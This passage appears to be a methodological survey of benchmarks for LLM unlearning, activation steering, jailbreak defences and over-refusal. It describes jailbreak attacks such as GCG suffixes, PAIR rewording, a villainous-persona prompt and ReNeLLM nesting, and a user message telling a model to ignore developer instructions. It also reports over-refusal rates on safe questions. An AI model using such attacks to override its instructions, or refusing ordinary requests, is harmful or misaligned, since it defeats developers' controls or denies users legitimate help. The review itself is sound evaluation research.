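Combining forgetting and retention scores into one number hides a judgement about how much retained knowledge a given amount of forgetting is worth. No judgement is needed if one method is at least as good as another on both scores and better on one. But Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found that often one method forgets more while another retains more. In their tests, gradient ascent removed more of the forget set than NPO, but NPO kept more of the model's other knowledge.

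They measured both with extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. A good method lowers extraction strength on the forget set and keeps it high on other material.

Their solution is to bring all methods to about the same level of retained performance and then compare only the forgetting. They do this by mixing the weights of the model before and after unlearning:

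mixed weights = (1 − α)·original + α·unlearned.

The mixed model is the original model at α = 0 and the fully unlearned one at α = 1. For each method, the protocol selects the largest α that keeps retained performance above a floor, such as 90% of its original level. It then measures how much of the forget set the mixed model can still reproduce.

Take two hypothetical methods, scored by extraction strength:

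| | Retained material | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Method A | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Method B | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Method A reduces the forget-set score to zero but greatly lowers the score on retained material. With a floor of 90%, the mixed model must score at least 0.72 on retained material. Suppose that both scores change linearly with α. Method A then reaches the floor at α = 0.2, where its forget-set score is 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.64. Method B is already above the floor without mixing, so it wins with its lower forget-set score of 0.40.

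### Whether the calibration is fair

The result in this example depends heavily on the floor. At 50%, method A needs no mixing either and wins with a forget-set score of 0.00 against method B's 0.40. Mixing can only weaken a method, so it can't help method B use the lower floor to forget more, although longer training might have. The result also depends on the assumption that scores change in a straight line with α. If method A's forget-set score had already dropped to 0.30 at α = 0.2, it would have won at the 90% floor as well. Wang and colleagues found that scores generally move in one direction as α grows, which makes the search for α workable but doesn't guarantee that mixing with the original model gives the best compromise a method could offer.

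The calibration also leaves some differences in retention. In the test where Llama 2 7B had to forget 5% of the authors, the floor was about 0.745, but the reported scores on retained material ranged from 0.711 to 0.778. Some comparisons are still valid. NPO and a version of gradient ascent that penalises changed predictions on the retain set both scored 0.721 on retained material, but the older gradient ascent approach forgot slightly more, with a forget-set score of 0.095 against NPO's 0.110. RMU did worse than NPO on both measures, scoring 0.711 on retained material and 0.403 on the forget set. GradDiff retained a little more than NPO (0.743) but forgot much less (0.339), so the original trade-off between retention and forgetting remains in a milder form.

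Dorna and colleagues object that extraction strength is too narrow a basis for the whole comparison. It doesn't measure privacy or show whether the model produces gibberish when someone asks about forgotten material. Under this metric, a lower score is also always better, even below the level of a retrained model. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out metrics that need a retrained model, because developers of large models can rarely produce one.

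Which side is right depends on why someone wants the material removed. For instructions on making a weapon, the right measure is close to how much a user can still extract for a given loss of other abilities. For a person who wants their data removed, it also matters whether the model reveals that it was trained on that data. In both cases calibration is fairer than comparing forgetting alone, because a method can no longer rank first by ruining the model. It would be fairer still to report results at several floors, along with the remaining retained scores.

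### How the preferred family changes with the test

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 methods on the biology part of WMDP, using Llama 3 8B Instruct, and sorts them into three families. Divergence-driven methods, such as GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. Representation methods, such as RMU, disrupt the model's internal activations. Rejection methods train the model to decline questions on the topic.

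Most studies on WMDP measure both forgetting and general ability with multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues added tests in which the model writes its own answer. To measure forgetting, they checked whether the model's answer still implied the correct one. To measure general ability, they used school mathematics problems and a test of following instructions.

NPO and RMU did about equally well on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse on the written tests. Fan and colleagues also gave the two unlearned models a question on the forbidden topic. Both models picked a wrong option, which counts as success on WMDP, but produced nonsense when they had to write an answer.

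Rejection methods looked poor on the multiple-choice test of forgetting, where only the chosen letter is scored, because a model trained to decline can still give the right letter a high probability. Results were more varied when models wrote out their answers. On this written test, DPO did best at forgetting among the rejection methods, and it scored about as well as the original model on written tests of general ability.

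| Test | Family that generally did better |
|---|---|
| Forgetting alone, with either type of question | Divergence-driven |
| Forgetting and general ability together | Representation, then rejection |
| Further training on forget-set material | Divergence-driven |
| Further training on unrelated tasks | Representation |
| Jailbreak prompts | Divergence-driven, ahead of representation |

(The last three rows leave out methods with extra protection against such attacks.)

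The divergence-driven family's lead on forgetting calls for some caution, because gibberish never implies the correct answer and a model that can no longer write about biology therefore gets an excellent score. Fan and colleagues suggest that the same damage may explain the family's resistance to jailbreaks. The second row is the better guide for a developer who wants a working model, although it weights forgetting and general ability equally, which is again a judgement. Two of the researchers, Fan and Liu, had helped to develop SimNPO, but its family ranks last in the combined result, so there is no sign that they favoured their own method.

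Individual methods also rank differently across studies. RMU is the strongest member of the leading family here and nearly ties for first in OpenUnlearning. Yet in Wang and colleagues' calibrated test, where models had to forget 10% of the authors, RMU was the worst of six methods on Llama 2 7B. It lowered the forget-set score only from 0.83 to 0.75, while GradDiff, last in OpenUnlearning's overall ranking, lowered it to 0.10 and came first. The studies used different models and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but none of them supports calling RMU or GradDiff good or bad without naming the test.

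### Tuning as a condition of fairness

Each of these methods has settings to choose, such as the learning rate and the weight on the retain loss. A new method can outperform the baselines simply because its developers tuned it carefully and ran the baselines with default settings. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this for gradient ascent and its variants, which earlier papers had often dismissed as ineffective. With a well-chosen weight on the retain loss, the variants matched or beat several newer methods.

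One way to make the comparison fairer is to give every method the same number of tuning trials. Dorna and colleagues allotted 27 to each, although the settings they list give 20 combinations for GradDiff and IdkNLL, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for the others. These differences are small. The range of settings can matter more than the number of trials, since 27 trials are of little use if the best learning rate lies outside the range they cover.

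As with steering strengths, unequal budgets also let luck distort the scores. Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 27 settings will score about 4 points too high, and the best of 3 about 1.7 points too high. Two identical methods would then appear to differ by more than 2 points. Equal budgets remove most of this gap, but both scores would still be too high. To remove the inflation, researchers have to choose settings on one set of questions and report results on another.

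*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports each method's TOFU results from the point in training with the highest forget quality. The same rule applies to every method, but it favours those whose scores swing widely during training, as Maini and colleagues observed with GradDiff. It also requires a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have when deciding when to stop training.

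Unlearning differs from ordinary machine learning in that, as Dorna and colleagues point out, the developer knows exactly what the model should forget, so it's legitimate to keep checking the forget set while tuning. This justifies using the material for tuning, but not the questions that produce the final score. A developer can tune on one set of questions about an author and keep both the differently worded questions and the retrained model for the final test.

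## Steering methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering method is worth using only if it works better than prompting and fine-tuning, does less damage, or keeps working where they fail. Earlier benchmarks covered too few methods and used tasks that were too small to test this, so Wu and colleagues built AxBench on a larger scale.

### AxBench

AxBench tests Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from public labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, so every concept has a matching feature. The training data for each concept is 72 answers that include it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's instruction.

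The model then answers ten everyday instructions per concept. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f). For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Any zero rating makes the overall score zero, so a model that only repeats the word "wedding" scores zero.

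For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five of the instructions, picked the best strength, and reported its score on the other five. This keeps the choice separate from the test, but five instructions are few for choosing among 14 strengths, so the choice will sometimes be poor. Prompting has no strength to set, so its score can't suffer from this problem.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
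|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested | 0.68 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Prompting performed best overall, though it only tied with LoReFT on the smaller 2B model. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, was the only steering method that came close to fine-tuning. The distinction between steering and fine-tuning depends partly on labelling. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, but LoReFT leaves the weights unchanged and learns an edit to the activations, and Yang and colleagues count it as steering. By that definition, the best steering method matched prompting on the 2B model.

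AxBench also tests whether each method can detect a concept in a text, and a method that detects concepts well may still steer poorly. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, was among the best detectors, but steering with its direction scored only 0.10. Wu and colleagues also used the training data to pick the autoencoder feature that detected each concept best. This improved detection a lot, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

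They attribute the poor result for autoencoders at least partly to the labels. An automatic pipeline wrote the labels, which tend to describe particular words rather than broader ideas. Steering with a mislabelled feature will fail the test even when the feature has a strong and consistent effect.

### Sparse autoencoders with better labels

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replied with a different way of labelling features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics. For every feature, they measured how much of each post it was active on, then looked for the tag that best matched the posts with high activity. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, kept only features that a separate score marked as likely to influence the model's output, and took the 50 best matches.

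On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting features scored about as high on several forums as the LoRA baseline from AxBench, but below prompting. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their original labels. These did about as badly as autoencoders had in AxBench, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from another difference in the test.

Most other methods in AxBench also learn from labelled examples, so the extra supervision isn't unfair in itself. The choice of concepts is a bigger problem. AxBench fixes the concepts first and requires every method to express them. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure searches a large dictionary of features and keeps the best-fitting pairs of feature and tag, so a concept without a good feature is never tested.

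The tags also seem to be easier concepts, because prompting scored higher on them than on the original labels. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the AxBench paper and didn't run it on the tags. Their result is good evidence that autoencoder features can steer a model much better than AxBench suggested, but showing that these features match LoRA would require training LoRA on the same tags.

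They also chose each feature's strength with 20 instructions, while AxBench used ten in total for choosing and testing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better choice of strength. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training may well explain why prompting wins, but someone choosing a method for a product has no reason to ignore an advantage the model already has. The objection is stronger if the aim is to learn what a model's features represent, which Jørgensen and Hansen consider the better use for autoencoders.

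### When the user contradicts the prompt

Some of the AxBench researchers also replied with *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RePS, a new method for training steering vectors. Ordinary training only makes the wanted answers more likely. RePS uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the answer with the concept when the vector is active, and the other answer when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. The same vector can then promote or suppress the concept.

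RePS was tested on four Gemma models, with the same number of tuning runs for each combination of method and training objective. The table gives scores from 0 to 2 for three tasks. For the two smaller models, the steering vector acts at the earlier of the two layers tested.

| Task and method | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express a concept: prompting | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
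| Express a concept: RePS vector | 0.76 | 0.89 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Suppress a concept: prompting | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Suppress a concept: RePS vector | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Suppress it while the user objects: prompting | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Suppress it while the user objects: RePS vector | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Prompting performs best on the first two tasks on every model except the smallest. In the last task, the developer wants to suppress one of 20 rule-like behaviours, and the user's message tells the model to disregard the developer's instructions. The steering vector does better than prompting on all four models in this task, and the gap is widest on the largest. A system prompt and a user's message both reach the model as text, so the user can contradict the prompt, and larger models are better at following instructions, including an instruction to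 ignore earlier ones. The vector acts on the model's activations, which a user who can only send messages cannot edit.

This advantage depends on the layer at which the vector is applied. At the later layer, the vector scored 0.56 on the 2B model and 0.52 on the 9B model, both below prompting. The advantage also depends on the attack and on the position of the prompt. In a second test on the 12B model, the user's message contained a long series of examples that broke the developer's rule. The vector did much better than a prompt placed before the message but only about as well as one placed after it, though a prompt in that position was more likely to leak its contents to the user. The attacks in both tests targeted the prompt, so neither test shows how the vector would perform against messages designed to counteract it.

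The best method depends on the threat model. Prompting is simpler and usually better when users cooperate, but a learned steering vector can be the better choice when users have a reason to override the developer, even though it scores lower on ordinary tests.

### Trade-off curves in place of single scores

AxBench counts only two kinds of side effect, lost relevance and lost fluency, and reports each method at one chosen strength per concept. SteerScope, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, covers more kinds of side effect and reports more than one strength per concept. It compares 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B: 19 that act on activations, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. Most of its concepts, instructions and judging rules follow AxBench.

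There are 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the model expresses the concept, and eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the instruction, and fluency
- language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions
- two measures of social bias
- truthfulness
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The last three metrics measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

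For each side effect, Yang and colleagues compare the steered model with the same model at steering strength zero and divide the loss by the metric's full range. Their composite score is the plain average of the eleven results. A composite of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of ten percentage points.

They then run each adjustable method at up to 14 strengths and plot concept expression against the composite score. The curve shows how much damage a method does at each level of success. A single point can mislead, because a researcher could make a method look gentle by choosing a low strength, or effective by choosing a high one.

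Any activation method that expressed the concept better than a prompt written for that concept also caused larger side effects. The strongest activation method was A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer and a gate that adjusts the strength for each token. At its chosen strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that learn from the model's outputs generally had a better trade-off between concept expression and side effects than methods that only compare activations, such as difference of means.

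The next table shows results on the 9B model for 50 concepts. The first four columns of figures are changes from the unsteered model on English instructions, on a scale from 0 to 2. Overall gain uses AxBench's harmonic mean. The last column is the share of that gain left, on average, when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain | Kept in other languages |
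|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 95% |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 86% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 94% |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 88% |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not reported |

A-PSR scores higher than prompting under AxBench's formula. It expresses the concept more strongly but also does more damage, so it is not better all round. A developer who cares mostly about expressing the concept could still reasonably prefer it.

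Weighting the metrics equally in the composite score is also a judgement, because it treats a loss in mathematics as being as bad as an equal loss in fluency. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figure dropped to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. The result doesn't depend on equal weights, but someone who cares about only one or two side effects may find a method that beats prompting.

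The random direction from the shuffled control had almost no effect at its chosen strength, so the larger gains in the table can't come from disturbing the activations in just any direction. On the 9B model, two published methods, Spherical Steering and AUSteer, were no better than the random direction at getting the model to express the concepts.

### Choosing the strength, the prompt and the amount of data

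Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength by its overall score on the full set of English test questions, which they acknowledge may make the scores somewhat optimistic. Most adjustable methods were scored at 14 strengths and prompting was scored only once, so any luck in the choice favours steering. This problem therefore probably doesn't undermine the finding that steering didn't beat prompting. It makes the ranking among steering methods less certain, since FLAS was scored at only five strengths.

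The selection rule accounts for relevance and fluency but not the other nine side effects, so it may pick a strength that worsens mathematical performance or raises compliance with harmful requests when a slightly lower one would not. The curves avoid this problem because they include every strength tested.

Each of the two prompts gives a single point rather than a curve, and the two points are far apart. The fixed prompt, which tells the model to bring in the concept even if the answer makes no sense, produced stronger expression than A-PSR but lost far more relevance. The wording of a prompt seems to work a bit like steering strength. A fuller comparison would test prompts ranging from a gentle suggestion to a strict command and draw a curve through those as well.

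The amount of training data can also change which method ranks higher. With all 144 examples per concept, A-PSR had a larger overall gain on the 9B model than prompting did (1.18 against 1.03). In a separate test with 24 examples, A-PSR gained 0.91 and prompting 1.06, while LoRA's gain fell to 0.09. The two tests also used different decoding methods, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Difference of means kept a relatively large share of its effect with few examples, but its effect was smaller to begin with.

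The results in other languages were worse on the smaller model. Prompting kept all of its overall gain there, A-PSR kept 92%, and difference of means kept only 46%. The drop came mainly from side effects. With difference of means, the concept appeared about as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.61, which a test that measured only the concept would have missed.

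### Mapping the side effects

SteerScope steers towards topics such as those in AxBench and measures a fixed list of side effects. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) studies how steering one safety-related behaviour changes others. It tests five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, steering the models to refuse less, to make fewer false or unsupported claims, or to show less social bias. It then measures the effects across nine areas of safety and reliability, using 18 datasets.

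Their measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

effectiveness = average of (steered − original)/(1 − original).

Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.5. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

√(average of (steered − original)²),

taken over the datasets outside the target area. Because it squares each change, gains and losses both count. If steering raises one score by 0.10 and lowers another by 0.10, the entanglement is 0.10, whereas SteerScope's composite would be zero. Entanglement is the better measure for a developer who wants nothing else to change. The composite is better for one who is happy to accept accidental improvements.

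Steering's side effects were largest on social behaviours, such as whether the model flatters users or tries to prolong a conversation, with losses of up to 76%. Reasoning hardly changed. Steering against false claims also shifted the models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another. Two methods that remove a direction from the activations, instead of adding one, were generally the most effective at reducing refusals and bias, but other methods did better against false claims on some models.

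Siu and colleagues also rank methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement, but this ratio can favour a method that has little effect. For example, a method with an effectiveness of 0.07 and entanglement of 0.01 would get a ratio of 7, while one with 0.60 and 0.10 would get 6. Something similar happened with bias, where one method had ratios above 7 on two models despite low effectiveness. A curve of effectiveness against entanglement would show both numbers.

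A filter limited the damage by discarding any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusals and false claims, but entanglement (side effects on other behaviours) often more than doubled. Two studies could therefore report quite different side effects for the same method if only one used such a filter. Applying the steering vector only to prompts that seemed to need it gave a better balance between effectiveness and side effects for refusals, but not for bias, where the test for relevant prompts triggered too often.

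### One fixed setting under changing conditions

A developer has to pick one steering strength before knowing what users will write. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering under this constraint. They used multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal and hallucination to test four steering methods on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each method, they chose a strength on separate calibration questions and kept it fixed for every later test.

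Each method then goes through three pass-or-fail tests, called gates. The first is whether steering produces the intended behaviour on normal inputs, the second is whether the model keeps its general abilities, and the third is whether the effect survives changes such as a new role for the model, a translated question or an encoded one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a difference-of-means method raised accuracy on the hallucination questions from 0.58 to 0.84, while a principal-components method lowered it to 0.28. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the difference-of-means method left accuracy at 0.58. Its effect on the 7B model also weakened when the prompt gave the model a different role.

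This design avoids choosing the strength on the test questions, but a single setting can also mislead. Ding and colleagues choose the strength that gives the most control, without considering general ability, so a method might fail the second gate when a slightly weaker setting would have passed both. Pass-or-fail results also don't show how close a method came to passing. Combining the two approaches would be better, with a curve to show what a method can do and a marked point, chosen on separate data, to show what a developer would probably get.

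### A matrix of 67 behaviours

The largest map of side effects comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, an August 2026 study of Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They listed 67 behaviours, from giving short answers to disclosing uncertainty, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each. The measurement works as follows:

1. Find the range of strengths at which the model still writes normal text.
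2. Generate answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, four times each.
3. Have a judge model rate every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.
4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line through the ratings as the strength changes.
5. Average the slopes over the prompts.

The result is a matrix in which the entry in row i and column j shows how much steering behaviour i changes behaviour j. Filling in the matrix for one model takes about 128,000 answers. Depending on the model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, and Ong and colleagues analysed the side effects of those vectors.

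Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, which amounts to 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A shift between long, elaborate answers and short ones accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix, so a plain average over many side effects could count much the same change several times.

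The effect of steering one behaviour on another often depends on which of the two is steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Researchers commonly use the similarity between two steering vectors to predict whether steering with one will affect the other's behaviour. This method can't predict opposite effects, because the similarity is the same whichever vector is used for steering. Even the best version of it explained only 23% of the variation.

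Ong and colleagues developed a forecast of steering effects that can vary with the steering direction and doesn't require generating steered answers. From ordinary text, they learned a linear map W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the layer where the steering vector v is applied. For each behaviour, they also trained a probe r that estimates the behaviour's rating from the later activations. The forecast for a behaviour is the dot product of Wv and r. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less good at predicting which behaviours would change most. The forecast can help a developer decide what to test first, but it gets the sign wrong too often to replace testing.

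Neither the matrix nor SteeringSafety's comparison has a prompting baseline. A prompt that asks for thorough answers would probably also change their length and how much uncertainty they express. Some of the measured effects may therefore accompany the behaviour whichever method produces it. Building the same matrix with prompts would separate these effects from those specific to steering.

### How far results on small models carry

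AxBench and SteerScope both rely on Gemma 2, partly because trained autoencoders for it are freely available. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting with difference-of-means steering for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar but more varied results. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering slightly beat prompting at expressing personality traits, 90.8 to 87.9, but did far worse at imitating public figures, 51.4 to 89.1. Steered answers were also much less relevant, averaging 44 against about 80 for prompting. The steering average seems to include strengths well above the best one, so it probably overstates the loss of relevance at a sensible strength. The study still suggests that results for topics, such as AxBench's, may not apply to personality traits.

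In Wu and colleagues' tests of RePS, prompting kept its lead at expressing concepts on models of up to 27 billion parameters, and it generally scored higher on larger models. The larger models were also more likely to stop following the prompt when a user contradicted it. If both trends continue, prompting should remain hard to beat with cooperative users on today's much larger models, while learned vectors should keep their advantage with users who contradict the prompt. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies steered a model larger than 27 billion parameters, and the tests on the two largest models used fewer concepts and longer answers.

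Findings about side effects are less likely to transfer to other models. Siu and colleagues found a fairly stable ranking of methods across three sizes of Qwen 2.5, but the same intervention could push political answers in opposite directions on models from different families. A developer can use measurements on Gemma to decide which side effects to look for, but has to measure their size and sign again on the model they plan to use.

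## Jailbreak defences compared on fixed sets of attacks

A benchmark for jailbreak defences needs attacks, whereas a steering benchmark can use ordinary instructions as its test items. Until 2024, most teams picked their own attacks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. The papers differed even in how much text they let the model write, which could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under the keyword-matching judges then in use.

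### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image. Its developers tried to leave out requests that many people would make for good reasons. They set aside 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and don't allow anyone to tune a method on the test requests. Every model writes up to 512 tokens, and a version of Llama 2 13B trained as a judge scores most of the responses. An attack counts as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if, for example, the code it wrote doesn't work. This rule keeps a model from looking safe just because it is incompetent.

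Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them. Within a model family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

HarmBench standardises the attack methods, many of which generate new prompts for each model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) also keeps a library of the prompts that each attack produced, along with the model's responses and a judge's verdicts. The benchmark pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, uses a judge based on Llama 3 70B, and has a public leaderboard. To test a defence, Chao and colleagues took the prompts that an attack had found for an undefended model and sent them to the same model with the defence switched on. The table gives the ASR on Vicuna.

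| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| AIM | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |

GCG adds strings of odd-looking text to a request. The perplexity filter blocks improbable text, so it stops nearly all of these prompts. PAIR has another language model reword the request, and AIM is a handwritten prompt that gives the model a villainous persona. Both attacks use normal sentences, so the filter stops none of them. Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks what is left, does worst of the three defences against GCG but best against everything else, so a benchmark containing only GCG would almost reverse the ranking.

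The two benchmarks also report different success rates for the same attack: GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat 31.8% of the time in HarmBench and 3% of the time in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute JailbreakBench's lower GCG scores mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. The models in JailbreakBench also generated only 150 tokens per response. An ASR from one benchmark therefore cannot serve as a baseline for a defence tested on the other.

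### The case for reusing attacks

Reusing stored attacks takes much less computing time than generating new ones for each defence. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GCG needs about 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to produce one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, rerunning it on 100 requests would take about 33 hours for every defence, whereas testing a stored prompt takes only one response from the model. Chao and colleagues also wanted people without their own graphics processors to be able to run the whole test through cloud services.

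A public library of stored attacks also lets another team rerun the same test and check each verdict. This was harder before, because many papers had withheld their prompts and some websites that collected jailbreaks had gone offline.

Finally, a fixed set tests every defence against the same attacks. If researchers tailor the attacks to each defence, one may look weak only because someone worked harder to break it. Luo and Han add that attacks chosen with particular defences in mind could look cherry-picked, and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources.

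However, Chao and colleagues say that a proper test needs attacks tailored to the defence, and that reused prompts found on an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. A high rate on a fixed set therefore shows that a defence is weak, but a defence with a low rate may still fail against tailored attacks.

### CASCADE's four steps

The largest recent comparison of this type is CASCADE, which Luo and Han published in September 2026. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences, all of which work without access to the model's weights. Some are input or output filters, and others change the prompt. The selection has four steps:

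1. Group similar attacks, give all attacks in a group the same number of tries, and run them on six undefended models. Five attacks go forward to represent the groups.
2. Measure how much each defence, or combination of defences of the same type, lowers the quality of ordinary answers. Keep the four best in each size of combination.
3. Test the survivors against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, with the same number of tries as before.
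4. Combine the preferred defences of different types and repeat both tests.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different needs. Usefulness here is how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers over a reference model's on ordinary instructions.

| Priority | Defences | Average cut in ASR | Change in usefulness | Size of added models (parameters) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
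| Security | 2 input filters, a safety reminder, 3 output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |
| Usefulness | 2 input filters, 2 output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Low memory | 2 input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

The averages don't show some large gaps between the combinations. One of the five attacks, ReNeLLM, uses a language model to reword a request and place it inside an innocent-looking task. On GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 57% of requests against the low-memory combination and 7% against the security one. An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so the worst result for each combination matters at least as much as the average.

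Luo and Han chose the combinations partly by their scores on these five attacks, so the scores are somewhat inflated. They therefore ran a second test with two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 200 requests from HarmBench, few of which were in the first set. The combinations cut ASR by 85% to 100%. This is good evidence that the results hold for new requests and models, but little evidence about new attacks, because the second test used the same five.

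The main caveat, which Luo and Han state, is that they chose the attacks by how well they worked on undefended models. An attack that does poorly against an undefended model may still be good at getting past a particular filter, but CASCADE would have dropped it in the first step. They also left out the most advanced commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs. When every ASR is close to zero, a fixed set can't show whether an added defence helps.

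### Measuring over-refusal

The standard test for over-refusal is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" They come in ten types, including words with two meanings, violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are unsafe versions with small edits, such as killing a person instead of a Python process, and are used to detect models that answer everything.

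Röttger and colleagues had people label each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, even a wrong one. Full refusal includes responses that only suggest doing something else. In a partial refusal, the model might decline to discuss killing time at an airport and then list ways to pass the time there. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38%, or about 60% if partial refusals count.

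The choice of judge also affects the measured over-refusal rate. A classifier that looks for harmful content will correctly label a refusal as safe, but that label doesn't help measure over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared such a classifier with a search for typical refusal phrases, and the classifier usually gave lower over-refusal rates for fine-tuned models.

XSTest has also become easy for new models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions, but 15% to 45% of those in a newer test, FalseReject. The study also counted blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. On another hard set of harmless requests, the filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Researchers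 who test a model through its provider's service may therefore be measuring the provider's filter as well as any defence they added.

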